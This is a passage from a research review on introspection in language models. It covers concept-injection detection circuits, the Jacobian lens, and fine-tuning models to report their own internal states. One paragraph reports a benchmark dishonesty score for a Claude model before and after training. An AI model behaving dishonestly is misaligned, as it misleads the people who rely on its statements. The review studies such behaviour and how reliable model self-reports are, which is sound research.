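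Gemma 2 9B would be a reasonable model to start with, because it already has trained sparse autoencoders, which Ferrara has used. Cutting the link between "Texas" and "Austin" would probably be the hardest step, because later components may compensate for the cut. The experimenter would have to measure engagement again after every alteration, using more than one ablation method, and discard the conversations in which the methods disagreed about which answer relied more on the state.

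## How a report of an internal state is produced inside the model

A model that monitors its own states and one that merely reacts to disturbance could give the same answers in many experiments. Researchers have therefore begun to trace the steps between an injected vector and the model's reply, which can rule out some explanations that can't be ruled out from behaviour alone.

### A default "no" that an injection weakens

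In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced these steps mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They followed Lindsey's design, injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one.

The researchers then replaced the output of each later feed-forward step with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it from a run with an injection into one without.

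To look inside these steps, they used transcoders, separate networks that imitate a feed-forward step with a long list of mostly inactive features. They calculated how strongly each feature pushed the model towards "yes":

push = a · [w · (u_yes − u_no)]

Here a is the feature's activation, w is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that the final matrix uses to score the two words. The 200 features with the most negative values push hardest towards "no". Macar and colleagues call them gates. In ordinary text, many of them are active just before or during a negative answer to a question.

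The highest-ranked gate is most active when there is no injection. It weakens as the injection grows stronger, and also when the researchers subtract the concept vector instead of adding it. Restoring the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' weakened values into runs without an injection led the model to report a thought in up to 25.1% of them. The 200 features that most strongly promote a "yes" answer had almost no effect in the same tests. An injection therefore seems to work largely by weakening a default "no" rather than by promoting a "yes".

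A single feature can't produce this pattern, because its activation grows in only one direction. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that write in a direction that suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", most commonly in layer 38, just after the injection. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in ordinary text. For six example concepts, ablating all the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the highest-ranked gate.

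The evidence for the carriers is weaker than the evidence for the gates, because ablating the top-ranked carriers lowered detection only modestly. Macar and colleagues suggest that each carrier contributes a little and no small group is essential. This would be reasonable for a signal spread over so many features, but it makes the claim harder to test.

The gates affected naming less than detection. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injection, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. With the gates set back to their normal values, it still did so 46.2% of the time. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are separate. The gates are concentrated in layers 45 to 61, which may explain why the preference for "yes" that the logit lens showed in other models shrank in the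 late layers.

### Testing for a single direction

Some concept vectors might simply point along a direction that makes the model say yes. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into those the model detected at least 32% of the time and those it detected less often, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. If only that direction mattered, exchanging the vectors' components along it should have exchanged the groups' detection rates. It went only part of the way, and exchanging everything except that component did nearly as much:

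| Concepts | Original vectors | Component along the direction exchanged | Everything else exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Researchers also subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result. If a single direction d determined whether the model detected an injection, it could never detect both A − B and B − A, because their dot products with d have opposite signs. The model detected both for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, but for only 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones.

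A − B and B − A have the same length, so a detector that measured only a vector's length would also respond to both. Macar and colleagues considered vector length and rejected it as an explanation of which concepts the model detects. A vector's projection onto a single direction accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 62% for the activations of 4,500 features later in the model.

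### Greater sensitivity or greater willingness

Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in activation space. At an injection strength of 2, removing that direction from Gemma raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

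Removing the refusal direction may have made Gemma more likely to report what it already detected, without making it any more sensitive. Without the direction, its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.81 (0.35 + 1.45). A model with the same d′ and a hit rate of only 10.8% would give a false alarm in about 0.12% of sham trials, or one in 850, so an experiment could easily record none. Such a change in reporting would support Macar and colleagues' view that ordinary prompts bring out only part of the model's ability. The gates still weakened during injections in this version of the model, so they aren't just part of the refusal mechanism.

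In a second change, the researchers trained a single vector and added it to the output of the feed-forward step in layer 29, whether or not there was an injection. The training examples used 400 concepts and gave the correct reply for each trial. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points and false alarms stayed at zero, so a greater tendency to say yes can't easily explain the gain.

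Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly amplifies an existing mechanism, because it also helped with injections in later layers and the same layers remained important. But with the vector added, the highest-ranked gate contributed less and features in the late layers contributed more. The vector was also trained on correct answers, so its success doesn't show that the original pathway could have done as well.

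### Whether to report a change and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) that transcoders only approximate a model, so their features may not match its own computation. They therefore studied attention heads, in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or left all ten unaltered, and the model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own reply as evidence.

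Averaged over six sets of labels, the models located 54.5%, 44.3% and 66.0% of the injections, while guessing among the positions would locate 10%. These figures are for concepts that had worked especially well in earlier trials. When nothing was injected, the models correctly answered "none" 89.4%, 62.8% and 87.8% of the time.

The injections came at layer 0 or layer 3, so they might have acted much like changing the word. Zou and colleagues checked this by replacing the word with the concept's name and injecting nothing. The models then gave the concept's label at most 10.7% of the time. This makes it less likely that they were just picking out an odd word. However, the instructions asked about an added vector, so a model that noticed the replacement could reasonably have answered "none".

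The researchers searched the middle layers of each model for 32 heads that together had the most influence on whether it reported a position. They call these gate heads, which are not the same components as Macar and colleagues' gate features. They also reset individual heads to their values from a run without an injection, and found one or two in a later layer that mattered most for naming the right position. They call these router heads. The table gives the share of trials in which each model answered "none" although there was an injection:

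| Heads reset | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router heads | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate heads | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Gate heads, with router outputs supplied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

The last row shows that position information alone doesn't produce a report. With the gate heads reset, the models mostly answered "none" even though the router heads supplied a position. In runs without an injection, copying in the gate heads' outputs from an injected run raised position reports from 10.6% to 41.8% in Qwen, 37.2% to 69.3% in Llama and 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma.

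The router heads read the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen gave that word's label in 63.2% of trials and Llama in 70.0%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which followed the redirected attention in 36.0% of trials and gave the correct label in 27.6%. In another experiment, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3% to 5%.

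The evidence is stronger for the router heads than for the gate heads, because changing only a few router heads redirects the answer. The 32 gate heads are about 3% to 4% of all heads, but in Llama and Gemma they make up a quarter of the heads in the layers the researchers searched. An optimisation procedure also chose them for their effect on reporting. Still, they had more effect than random groups of the same size, and the effect carried over to new concepts, words and labels.

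Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with those they located poorly. The main change in the keys that gate heads read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the heads' queries responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A model may therefore fail to report a change because its heads respond to it weakly, even if the change is as large as one it would report.

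Macar and colleagues found that ablating attention had little effect but that one feed-forward step had a large effect. Zou and colleagues' results probably differ because attention has to carry the signal from an earlier word in their task but not in Lindsey's design.

### The concepts a model is ready to put into words

Neither study shows which ordinary states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses this with the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to mention now or later. The lens measures how a small change to the state after block m affects the final state at the same position and every later one:

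Jₘ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₘ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

It then multiplies the current state by Jₘ and decodes the result with the model's final matrix:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jₘ xₘ))

The method would be the same as the logit lens if Jₘ left every vector unchanged. The averaging picks out states that generally make the model more likely to use a word, rather than states that lead to it in only one context. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

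A few of these word directions can reconstruct part of an activation, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-space component. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this component matters more for reports than the rest of the activation, the researchers built concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance.

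The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. Swapping only the J-space part of the representation put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they injected each part as a "thought", the J-space part again produced far more reports. The remainder had almost no effect once they prevented it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

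This result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. An experiment on reasoning avoids some of that circularity. The researchers fitted probes for unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each probe in the same way, into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the final answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainders, which carried most of the variance, changed it in 28%, or in 6% if the concept couldn't re-enter the J-space.

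Researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task. After this training, it behaved more honestly even without interruptions, and its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethical concepts that the training had added to the J-space raised the score to 0.22, so concepts a model is ready to express can affect its behavior even when it doesn't express them.

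The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's processing becomes available to many systems at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. The 10% figure is not an estimate of how much a model could report, because a small share of the variance can carry a lot of information and the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name.

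### Circuits outside the reportable part

A model can use information without having it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width. When the model continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". When they changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, the model answered "65" instead, but the same change had no effect on where it broke the line in the continuation task.

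The model therefore seems to have one representation of the length for breaking lines and another for answering questions. The two normally agree, so its answer is accurate. But if an experimenter altered only the representation that the line-breaking circuit uses, the model might keep reporting the old length. A report about a circuit can therefore be right without depending on the activations inside that circuit.

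Circuit engagement would be harder to report than a length. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model might be able to report these intermediate results, but a list of active concepts doesn't include how much each one contributed to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can't show how the concepts relate to one another. In the Dallas example, "Texas" could be in the J-space whether the route through that concept supplied most of the answer's lead or hardly any of it.

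A model may still be able to report on a circuit that lies outside the J-space, since a question can bring its information into that space, but the timing of the question may matter. In one experiment, researchers put a question before a passage. The word "past" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage if they asked when the events took place, but not if they asked for the next word, even though the model needed the tense for both. A question asked in advance can therefore change the processing it is about. If the question comes afterwards, the model may have to recompute the information from the text.

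### When in training the ability appears

Pretrained models seem unable to detect an injection. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in 42.3% of sham trials and in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. The highest-ranked gate also weakened much less during an injection in this version.

Macar and colleagues then compared public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The first to detect injections with almost no false alarms was the one after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies so that it favours the better one over the worse. To isolate the cause, they took the version from just before that stage and gave it several kinds of brief further training:

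| Further training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The ability seems to come from the comparison between better and worse replies in training. Each subject area in the training data was enough on its own to produce some ability, and none was necessary. Macar and colleagues don't know why this training has such an effect. The negative values mean that the model reported a thought less often when one had been injected than when none had. This may be partly because injections can make replies incoherent, and the scoring counts incoherent replies as failures to detect.

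Studies that test whether a model can locate a disturbance appear to contradict this. The pretrained OLMo model that Rubin and colleagues tested could often pick out the disturbed sentence from a list. Fornasiere and colleagues tested ten versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from its first stage of pretraining and found that the ability to locate a disturbance emerged during that stage. The model could answer ordinary questions about the two sentences well before it could identify which one was disturbed, so its earlier inability to locate the disturbance wasn't just a failure to follow the question.

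These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. To locate a disturbance, a model only has to find which sentence differs from the others, but to detect one, it needs a standard for normal activations and a connection between departures from it and the word "yes". The pretrained Gemma's problem can't just be that it says yes too often, because it would then still have said yes more often after an injection than without one. Preference training may create the missing connection.

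*Steering Awareness* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers trained a model directly to detect injections. The effects of an injection moved through the layers almost as predictably before that training as after it, but the training changed the direction they ended up pointing in. When the researchers put the original model's version of these effects into the trained model, it didn't report an injection. The training had apparently redirected an existing pathway.

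Still, the studies of detection and location used different kinds of disturbance. Macar and colleagues injected a concept in a middle layer, while Rubin and colleagues altered one sentence near the bottom of the network and Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer. Asking one pretrained model to both detect and locate the same injection would show whether the task explains the difference in results.

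### Self-monitoring or anomaly detection

The pathway that Macar and colleagues found could work without representing the model's own state as altered. Its evidence carriers respond to things like geology or interjections, and its gates promote the answer "no". Enough unexpected activity weakens the denial, much as in the alarm that Singh and colleagues imagine. The same model, Gemma 3 27B, reported injections more often after Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompt than after real injections. If that prompt weakened the same gates, they would be detecting something unusual without distinguishing an altered state from strange text.

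Zou and colleagues favour a reading closer to self-monitoring. In their experiments, a model could have information about the position of a change and still answer "none" because of its gate heads. The model therefore processes information about the change before answering, rather than translating the change directly into an answer. They consider this indirect evidence that the model meets Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. In their view, anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection, so finding an anomaly detector doesn't rule introspection out.

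They also argue that the mechanism isn't a general anomaly detector. When they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models named the right position in 0% to 6.7% of trials and reported a position no more often than without an injection. But they had chosen the concepts that worked best, without filtering the random vectors in the same way. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that many models can detect random noise, at least when it affects a whole sentence at every layer. An anomaly detector could be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so detecting concepts better than random vectors doesn't establish that a model monitors itself.

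Gurnee and colleagues found a possible sign of self-monitoring without injection. They told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the pretrained version of the model, and it never appeared when they told either version to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. They haven't shown that "damn" is a response to the failure, and the instruction alone might produce it.

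The anomaly reading assumes less about what the gates do and explains the injection results about as well. Recording the gates during the obsessive prompt would help test it. An experimenter could also weaken the gates and ask Gemma whether it has hands. If it said yes, the gates would suppress yes answers in general. If it still said no but reported an injected thought, the gates would at least be specific to questions about its internal state.

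## Training a model to report its internal states

A model may fail to report a state because nothing in its training linked that state to words. Researchers can try to supply the link by measuring the state with an interpretability tool, treating the measurement as the correct answer, and fine-tuning the model until its replies match. This worked in Ferrara's positive control, where a fine-tuned copy of Qwen made no errors in 200 trials. But researchers train linear probes in much the same way, from activations with known labels, so the fine-tuned model may just have a probe built into its weights.

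Naphade and colleagues' definition of introspection doesn't exclude a probe built into the model, because such a probe computes a function of the activations without any outside instrument. The probe could also be accurate, grounded and internal in Lindsey's sense. The source of the training labels doesn't settle whether a model's reports are introspective either, since children learn words like "hungry" from adults who name their states for them. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour, which training could in principle produce.

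Singh and colleagues are more cautious and left specially trained models out of their experiments, because fine-tuning may add a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. A built-in probe for one state would give a user no information about any other. It therefore matters whether trained reports extend to states that the labels didn't cover, and whether a different model could learn to give the same reports equally well.

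### A model explaining itself and another model explaining it

The privileged access hypothesis, which *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests, predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. The researchers use an existing tool T to answer a question q about a target model M. They then fine-tune an explainer model E to minimise

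loss = −log p_E(T(M, q) | q)

so that the explainer learns to give the tool's answer. The target stays fixed. Even if both start as the same model, the explainer ends up as a modified copy, and in two of the three tasks it receives the target's activations as an artificial input token. In those tasks it is a probe in the same sense as an Activation Oracle, but the comparison can still show whether sharing the target's original weights helps.

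One task is to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The explainers learned from existing descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers tested them on 1,550 other features, on whole activations, and on differences between the activations for paired prompts. To score a description, they had a separate model use it to predict how active the direction would be at each token. The scores below are 100 times the correlation between these predictions and the true values:

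| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature, better of two versions | 33.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
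| Llama 3.1 8B without explanation training | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen did, especially on the two kinds of vector absent from training. Llama also learned faster from limited data, reaching 71% of its final score on a separate measure of description quality with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

Singh and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to a shared representational space, and much of the table fits their account. Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, although it is a different model. The 70B model needs a projection, a learned matrix that converts the target's vectors to the 70B model's format. When the researchers first trained this matrix to match the two models' activations on the same text, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, and it matched the target's own copy on new features.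 It still scored lower on the other two kinds of vector, perhaps because one matrix per layer can't convert everything.

The researchers accept that a model is a better explainer when its activations are similar to those of the model it explains, and they treat this similarity as one way of measuring privileged access, whereas Singh and colleagues treat it as a reason not to infer introspection. They therefore disagree mostly about what counts as access, and more scores of this kind won't resolve that.

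### Predicting the outcome of a patch

Another of the three tasks is the closest trained equivalent to predicting circuit engagement. The target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace its activations at one token, in a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether this changes the target's answer and what the resulting answer will be. The answer changes in half of the examples.

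The table gives the share of fully correct predictions, and an F1 score for predicting whether the answer changes, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms:

| Target | Explainer | Fully correct | F1 for change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, not given the activation | 59.9% | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 77.5 |
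| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, not given the activation | 45.2% | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 75.1 |

Without explanation training, only 5.0% of Qwen's explanations of itself were fully correct, and only 3.2% of Llama's were. After training, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it.

A shared representational space can't easily account for this whole advantage. Qwen explained itself better without the activation than Llama explained Qwen with it, and an explainer that receives no activation has nothing to translate. Qwen may instead work out what the target would answer from facts that both copies store, which is closer to self-simulation than to reading a state. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Llama might also do better if it weren't given an activation in an unfamiliar format.

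Predicting a patch's effect is also easier in one respect than reporting engagement, because the explainer only has to determine whether the answer changes. If a patch cuts an answer's lead from 4.0 logits to 0.5, the answer stays the same, although engagement as defined earlier is 0.875. The patch also covers a block of layers at one token, which may contain parts of many circuits. And the explainer predicts the result of a described experiment on a frozen model, whereas activation introspection would require the model to report on an answer it was producing or had just produced.

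The training addresses one difficulty with engagement, since thousands of patching results could teach a model how its later layers usually react to an ablation. An experimenter could adapt the task by asking the model about an answer in its own conversation and using the share of the answer's lead that the ablation removes as the label.

In the remaining task, which concerns inputs, the explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was fully correct on 62.7% of questions about itself. But on questions about Llama, Qwen beat Llama's own copy by 33.1% to 18.2%, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers note that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other target. That comparison is weaker evidence of access, because one target may be easier to predict than the other.

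### Training on injected vectors

Experimenters who inject a vector into a model know which vector they added, so they can label the example without an interpretability tool. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to report vectors added only at the last prompt token, in layer 20 of 32. Half of the training examples had no injection, and the rest used 40 concepts at four strengths. The correct reply was "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept, or that the model detected no injected thoughts if there was no injection.

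Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and named the right concept in 0.4% of trials. After training, it detected 95% of injections of 20 new concepts at each strength. It named the concept correctly 85% of the time at the lowest strength and 55% at the highest, where it often got stuck repeating itself. The percentages after training are rough because there were only 20 trials at each strength. The model gave no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection, but those trials could differ only in the wording of the question and in random sampling, so they are weaker evidence than 60 different test cases would be.

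Success on new concepts shows that the model didn't just memorise 40 vectors, but it doesn't rule out a causal bypass. Training may have taught the model to detect a disturbance and then begin a sentence whose last word the vector can supply. In that case, the model would name new concepts almost as well as old ones. Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training, named more than half of the injected concepts when Macar and colleagues wrote the start of its reply. Giving DeepSeek the same opening words before this training would show how much of the naming it could already do. The single-token injection somewhat weakens the bypass explanation, because the injection's only remaining traces are in the stored keys and values when the model reaches the name.

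Fonseca Rivera argues that the reports meet Lindsey's internality criterion because the model says it has detected a concept before it names the concept. But every positive training example used that order, so the model would probably follow it however it arrived at the name. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents its own state as altered.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided the problem of naming by training Llama models to locate an injection among ten sentences. They varied the layer and strength during training and tested on 50 concepts they had left out. The table shows average accuracy over many layers and strengths, where chance is 10%:

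| Model | Before training | After training on concept vectors | After training on random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 16.8% |

Before training, the two larger models could already locate injections with 100% accuracy at their best layer and strength, so training mostly widened the range of injections they could locate. Only the smallest model seems to have gained an ability it lacked. The smaller gains in the larger models may be partly due to the choice of layers. Hahami and colleagues trained on injections at layers 0 to 15, which covers all of the 1B model but only the lower half of the 8B model, and then averaged the results over all layers of each model.

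Training on noise barely helped the 1B model locate concept vectors, which suggests that it had not learned to monitor its activations for disturbances in general. The noise may also have been too weak to learn from, since random vectors tend to disrupt the model less than concept vectors do.

Hahami and colleagues also report that training transferred to a task the models hadn't practised, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Llama 1B's average accuracy on it rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The starting score is odd because the researchers swapped the strengths within each pair of sentences, so a model that ignored strength should have scored about 50%. The low score suggests that the model tended to pick the weaker injection. If so, it was already sensitive to strength before training but gave the wrong answer, and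 the higher score afterwards isn't clear evidence of better access to its internal states.

### Learned preferences and planted behaviours

A random preference is another state with a known label. Plunkett and colleagues gave each fictional agent five random weights ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the agent chose whichever option had the higher score:

score = Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i, such as the ceiling height of a condo. The models saw 50 choices per agent. The researchers then estimated the weights each model had actually learned from its choices between new options. Those estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

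Training on correct reports for half of the agents helped GPT-4o-mini about as much as GPT-4o. For the other half, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's reported and learned weights rose from 0.50 to 0.75. The researchers used the intended weights as labels, rather than the learned ones, so that the models couldn't improve just by learning how their preferences typically deviated from the intended values. They also report that the training improved the models' descriptions of preferences the models had before any fine-tuning.

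Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a correct report could come from a stored description of the agent. Training on reports may make such descriptions easier to retrieve without giving the model access to the computation that produced a particular choice.

Anthropic's introspection adapters make it harder to succeed by memorising the labels. The researchers train one adapter, a small add-on to the weights, on many fine-tuned copies of a base model, each with its own known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context. The right answer differs from copy to copy, so an adapter that always gave the same answer would usually be wrong, and it has to use something in the copy it is attached to. The reports are more accurate with larger models and more varied training behaviours.

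### When behaviour moves away from the labels

Fine-tuning changes a model, so labels based on the original model's answers can become wrong during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this in *Introspective Coupling* to test whether a model merely imitates its labels. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. They took the labels from the original model's actual answers with and without the cue.

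Training minimised

loss = −log p(label) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

where the second term penalises the model when its answers move away from those of the original version. The penalty reduced this drift but didn't eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the label states that the answer would change to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, a correct explanation of its current behaviour has to contradict the label.

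When the label and current behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% for judgements about people's conduct in personal stories, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. Guo and colleagues checked that the new behaviour wasn't simply easier for any model to predict. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

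The model could also explain new behaviour. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without any explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of these questions. A model that had learned to explain but hadn't seen the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance.

To look for a shared mechanism, Guo and colleagues patched activations from one hint question into another and measured how far the patch moved the answer and the explanation:

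shift = (patched − target) / (source − target)

where each term is an output logit, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully reproduced the source's result. Across layers and positions, the shifts in answers and explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The same activations therefore seem to influence both, as they would if the model simulated its answers in order to explain them.

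These results count against the idea that the model memorised which prompts go with which explanations, but not against the idea that it has a built-in probe. A probe reads the current activations, so its output can follow a change in behaviour even if all its labels came from an earlier version of the model. The reports also concern what the model would answer rather than how it arrives at the answer.

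It's less clear when this coupling appears. In an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, it appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60% or below. But training Qwen entirely on Llama's labels also produced the coupling, although the two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations of itself were 69% accurate with Llama's labels, compared with 88% with its own. The share of correct labels therefore can't be the only factor, and random errors may do more harm than another model's consistent ones.

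Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue. A 2026 LessWrong post on training models to predict and explain themselves reports broader transfer. After training on varied questions about how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour, a model got better at predicting the influence of hints in datasets it hadn't trained on.

### Learning to report a different state

A model can also learn to report something other than what the labels measure. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They call this probability accuracy and compare it with the consistency of the answer:

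consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives one of four options 90% and splits the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.69 whether that option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.90 in one case and 0.03 in the other.

The models' stated estimates barely correlated with accuracy before training (0.04), but the correlation rose to 0.73 after training, on topics left out of the training data. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trained estimates came from a linear probe added to the end of the network and not from the model's words. Training also changed the rest of the network so much that it could no longer answer the questions, so in effect a modified copy with a probe attached was predicting the original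 model's accuracy. This is the clearest case of fine-tuning partly building a probe into the weights.

Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more the estimate followed consistency rather than accuracy. For arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. For new medical topics, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. A model that confidently chose a wrong answer on an unfamiliar topic therefore tended to predict that it would be right.

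Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can assess its consistency on any question from its own state, but can predict its accuracy only where training has shown it how well it does. The ability to predict consistency also emerged earlier in training. When they attached the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, so the consistency signal isn't just a readout of the final probabilities.

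Training on layer-wise agreement could go wrong in the same way. Agreement probably correlates with consistency on most prompts, since questions that are easy for the model are likely to produce both. A model trained to report agreement might therefore report consistency instead and still score well. An experimenter would notice only on prompts where the two differ, such as one where the layers favour competing answers until late in the network but the final answer is nearly certain.

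### Training on interventions

Training on a larger number of ordinary prompts may not correct this mistake. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and agreement is high on 90% of the easy ones and low on 90% of the hard ones. A model that predicts agreement only from how hard a question looks will be right 90% of the time. Further training could teach it to recognise the exceptions from their wording, because on ordinary inputs the text determines the activations.

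Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each prompt to decide whether to raise or lower agreement by altering the activations. Over many trials, every prompt appears equally often with each label. Judging by the text alone therefore gives 50% accuracy, and the model can do better only by using something that the intervention changed. Training on ordinary prompts rewards the model when its report R matches the internal state H as it occurs without intervention, whereas training on interventions rewards it when R matches H under do(H), where the experimenter sets H while the text stays the same.

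*Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) requires a grounded report to vary with the hidden state under an intervention while the prompt and its examples stay fixed. The report also shouldn't switch to a different source if the experimenter changes the examples but not the intervention. Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that grounding matters in practice because a model that relies on stored knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking", may be wrong in unfamiliar contexts, and training can't supply stored knowledge for all of them.

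The studies differ in how far their training removed the text as a source of answers:

| Training | What varied while the text stayed the same | What the model could learn instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting injections (Fonseca Rivera) | Whether a vector was present, and which one | To react to a disturbance and let the vector supply the name |
| Locating injections (Hahami and colleagues) | Which sentence was altered | To pick the sentence that stands out |
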